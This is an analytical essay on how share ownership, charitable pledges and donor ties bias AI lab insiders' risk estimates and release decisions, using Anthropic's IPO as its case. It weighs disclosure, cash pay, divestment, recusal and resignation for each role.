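The best objection to paying evaluators in cash is that colleagues may take an alarm more seriously when it comes from an evaluator who owns shares, because raising it loses that evaluator money. Colleagues may also feel more loyal to someone paid the same way they are. The commenter who raised this under Scholl's proposal still favored cash on balance. Someone replied that the idea was backwards, because a company with good procedures would decide in advance what to do at each level of risk, regardless of how much the evaluator had sacrificed.

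Whether a stake helps depends on what effect the audience thinks the shares have. The table extends the earlier invented example of a listener who initially considers a high figure and a low one equally likely.

| Speaker | Says "20%" if the evidence supports a high figure | Says "20%" if it supports a low figure | Listener's odds after hearing "20%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shares | 80% | 20% | 4 to 1 |
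| Shares that a warning would hurt | 40% | 5% | 8 to 1 |
| Shares that a warning might hurt or help | 65% | 32.5% | 2 to 1 |

The last row is the average of the row above it (90%) and the figure for the earlier speaker who had a stake in alarm (60%). A warning that clearly costs the speaker money is the most convincing of the three. But if the listener can't tell whether the warning costs the speaker money or makes them money, it is less convincing than the same warning from someone with no shares.

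Everyone inside a company knows that canceling a model would lower the value of the company's shares. A participant in the Carlsmith exchange thought an employee could persuasively tell colleagues that they would all lose money together. The same participant recommended being as free of conflicts as possible when speaking to the public, because so many people believe that talk of extinction is good for business. The reception of Hubinger's post supports this.

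The table also shows that the shareholder who would lose money by giving a warning does so in only 40% of the high cases, half as often as the person with no shares. A lab that relied on such shareholders would hear more convincing warnings, but it would miss many that it needed.

Insiders can also be more credible if they started their work before there was money in it. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) vouches for his former manager, Hubinger, by pointing out that Hubinger has worked on these dangers for almost a decade, since long before language models were profitable. Like the earlier defenses of Hubinger's post, this is better evidence that he is sincere than that his estimate is right.

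### Why pledged shares are still an interest

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. A founder with $20 billion of shares would keep $4 billion. If the share price halved, the founder would lose $2 billion personally and have $8 billion less to give. A founder who wants to cure diseases or prevent AI disasters may care more about having less to give than about the personal loss.

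The company also matches employees' gifts with its own shares. It adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for each that newer employees pledge, according to UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. Early employees can have up to half their equity matched, and later ones up to a quarter. The table applies these terms to employees who start with $10 million of shares and pledge the maximum the company matches.

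| | No pledge | Newer employee | Early employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee keeps | $10 million | $7.5 million | $5 million |
| Charities are due | 0 | $5 million | $20 million |
| Employee's loss if the shares halve | $5 million | $3.75 million | $2.5 million |
| Charities' loss if the shares halve | 0 | $2.5 million | $10 million |

The pledge halves the early employee's personal stake but raises the total amount that depends on Anthropic's success from $10 million to $25 million. This could make the conflict smaller or larger, depending on how much the employee cares about the charities, so the most generous employees may have the most to lose from a pause.

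About half of Anthropic's employees take part in the match, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. UA.News reports a TechCrunch estimate that employees may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company might add about $53 billion. Anthropic has also put 5% of its shares into its own public-benefit fund. The fund's holding may grow by another 2 percentage points if the share price passes $124.50, which is 50% above the offer price, so a higher price would benefit the causes it supports through both more valuable shares and a larger holding.

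The employee who thought shares were a minor bias had legally pledged half of them to charity. Colleagues with vastly larger holdings wanted to fund much the same causes, so the employee argued that someone with no shares would still have 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed. If that is right, giving up shares does little to remove this altruistic interest, and people outside the company who care about the same charities have it too.

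The charities that receive the money acquire the interest more directly. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL, so a charity expecting a gift stands to lose if the price falls before then. Even if it sells donated shares as soon as they arrive, it is still exposed through the gifts it expects later. Suppose a safety group gets $2 million of its $5 million annual budget from Anthropic's staff, who give in proportion to their wealth. If the share price halves, the group loses $1 million a year and may have to lay off employees. That risk gives its director a reason to avoid supporting a pause, even if the director owns no shares.

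This matters most for groups that might check Anthropic's safety claims. Its policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's revision in early 2026, noted that its employees could become major donors to potential reviewers. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* compared how such groups handle gifts. METR refuses money from AI companies' executives and from people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and says that in practice it is usually stricter. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policies on gifts from lab employees. (Transformer discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving.)

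### Divestment and recusal

Selling the shares is the cleanest remedy for someone who has a financial interest and wants to keep their job, though it can mean losing influence. When Karnofsky explained why his wife, Daniela Amodei, didn't plan to sell all her Anthropic shares, he mentioned that they carried important voting rights. If a founder who fears catastrophe sells to investors who don't, the founder's judgment may improve while the company's decisions get worse. This argument applies to only a few people, because an ordinary researcher's votes make no difference to a company worth more than $1 trillion.

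Recusal removes a person from the decision but lets them keep their shares. An executive could still tell interviewers "10%" while taking no part in writing the company's official assessment. Finding a replacement is difficult because the executive's colleagues usually own shares too. Recusal from the official assessment therefore works only if the company has people without shares or brings them in from outside.

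Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints members of the company's board and advises on critical decisions, could help keep financial interests out of reviews of its risk reports. The trustees own no shares in the company and are paid only for their time and service, according to Anthropic's announcement that Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, had joined them. Since April 2026, Anthropic's scaling policy has given the trustees the power to request outside reviews of the reports and to approve the company's choice of reviewers. This prevents executives with billions in shares from choosing the reviewers alone. The safeguard would be weaker if a trustee ran a charity and hoped for donations from Anthropic employees.

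American law requires more than disclosure from federal officials. A criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, bars most executive branch employees from working on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. They must usually sell the asset or withdraw from the matter, unless they get a waiver or an exemption applies, as it does for many diversified funds. A similar rule would suit anyone who prepares an official estimate of AI risk.

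### Leaving the company

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, at 75, after a decade there. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and that the company had acted very responsibly. Both his warnings and his praise were easier to trust because he no longer worked there. But people who resign keep their vested shares, and few employees could give up a salary and still get the world's attention as easily as Hinton could.

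Resignation also lets people speak in ways that would be awkward for an employee. Nolan reported that Jacob Coxon, who quit before any of his Anthropic shares vested, addressed more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. But some employees can say a lot without leaving. Carlsmith negotiated the right to publish his views on AI without approval, provided he made clear that he spoke only for himself. He needs the company's permission only to write specifically about his work there, and said he would have a strong reason to leave if he couldn't write as he wanted.

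In October 2026 the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio went much further by calling on researchers who put safety first to quit frontier AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he wrote that safety teams weren't doing enough to slow a dangerous race, partly because their work sometimes conflicted with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He said he had long dismissed such dangers himself, believing what he needed to believe to continue the research he loved. His account is a warning against removing only financial interests, since love of the work was enough to bias him. The following month, when CBS News asked him in *We're racing towards huge dangers* about employees made rich by Anthropic's listing, he again said that those who care about humanity should reconsider their work.

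Bengio has an organizational interest in this advice. He founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safe AI, and in his letter he describes it as short of staff. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. An employee who left a lab for LawZero would have less reason to protect the lab's share price but a new reason to want governments to stay worried.

Bengio also conceded that people inside the labs have vastly more information than the public. Benton, who left Anthropic for METR, fears that a company could lose control of its systems without outsiders ever knowing. Rai (2026), in *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, quotes him as wanting to keep the public informed from the outside. To do that he will depend partly on what the companies let METR see, and his own knowledge of Anthropic's unreleased models will soon be out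 of date. (His post doesn't mention whether he kept any Anthropic shares.)

A well-informed speaker with a bias can easily be more useful than an ignorant one without it. Suppose that, leaving bias aside, an outsider's figure is typically wrong by 1.5 in log-odds and an insider's by 1, which gives squared errors of 2.25 and 1. If the insider's shares shift their figure by 0.5 in an unknown direction, their average squared error rises to 1.25, still much smaller than the outsider's. To cancel the insider's advantage, the shares would have to shift the figure by about 1.1, which means multiplying or dividing the odds by about three. These numbers are guesses, and a bias that a hundred colleagues share doesn't average out when they all speak. Still, the example suggests that excluding insiders from the public debate would be a mistake.

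If the most worried employees leave, the company's risk assessments are left to people who worry less. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky argues that some ways of reducing the danger are available only to a competitive AI company. He wouldn't look independent even if he resigned, because his wife would still have her stake.

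### Which roles need more than disclosure

| Role | Is disclosure enough? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lab employee giving a personal estimate | Yes | Nothing |
| Advocate, author or skeptic | Yes | Nothing |
| Lab head giving an interview | Yes | Nothing |
| Survey organizer | Usually | Published questions and data |
| Employee who judges whether a model is safe to release | No | Cash pay and no shares in the company |
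| Outside reviewer of a lab | No | No shares, and no gifts from the lab or its staff |
| Official who prepares a government estimate | No | Divestment or recusal |

Disclosure is enough for a personal estimate because listeners can compare it with other people's estimates and give it little weight. It would also be hard to justify silencing someone for owning shares or for running a campaign that depends on donations. Disclosure alone is harder to defend for a survey organizer, but other researchers can criticize the questions and reanalyze the answers.

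The people in the last three rows give judgments that others act on. If an evaluator with $10 million in shares approves a dangerous model, the public can't undo the release by later discounting the evaluator's judgment. Outsiders usually can't see the tests behind the decision, so they can't tell an honest mistake from a biased one. There are also few enough of these jobs that a company or government can fill them with people who have no stake, if it pays them properly.

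The hardest case is a founder who runs a lab, gives interviews and decides on releases. Disclosure is enough for the interviews. For release decisions, selling most of the founder's shares would remove much of the financial interest, but the founder might lose control of the company to someone less careful. A more realistic safeguard is to require a second approval for each release from people who own no shares and don't depend on the founder's donations.
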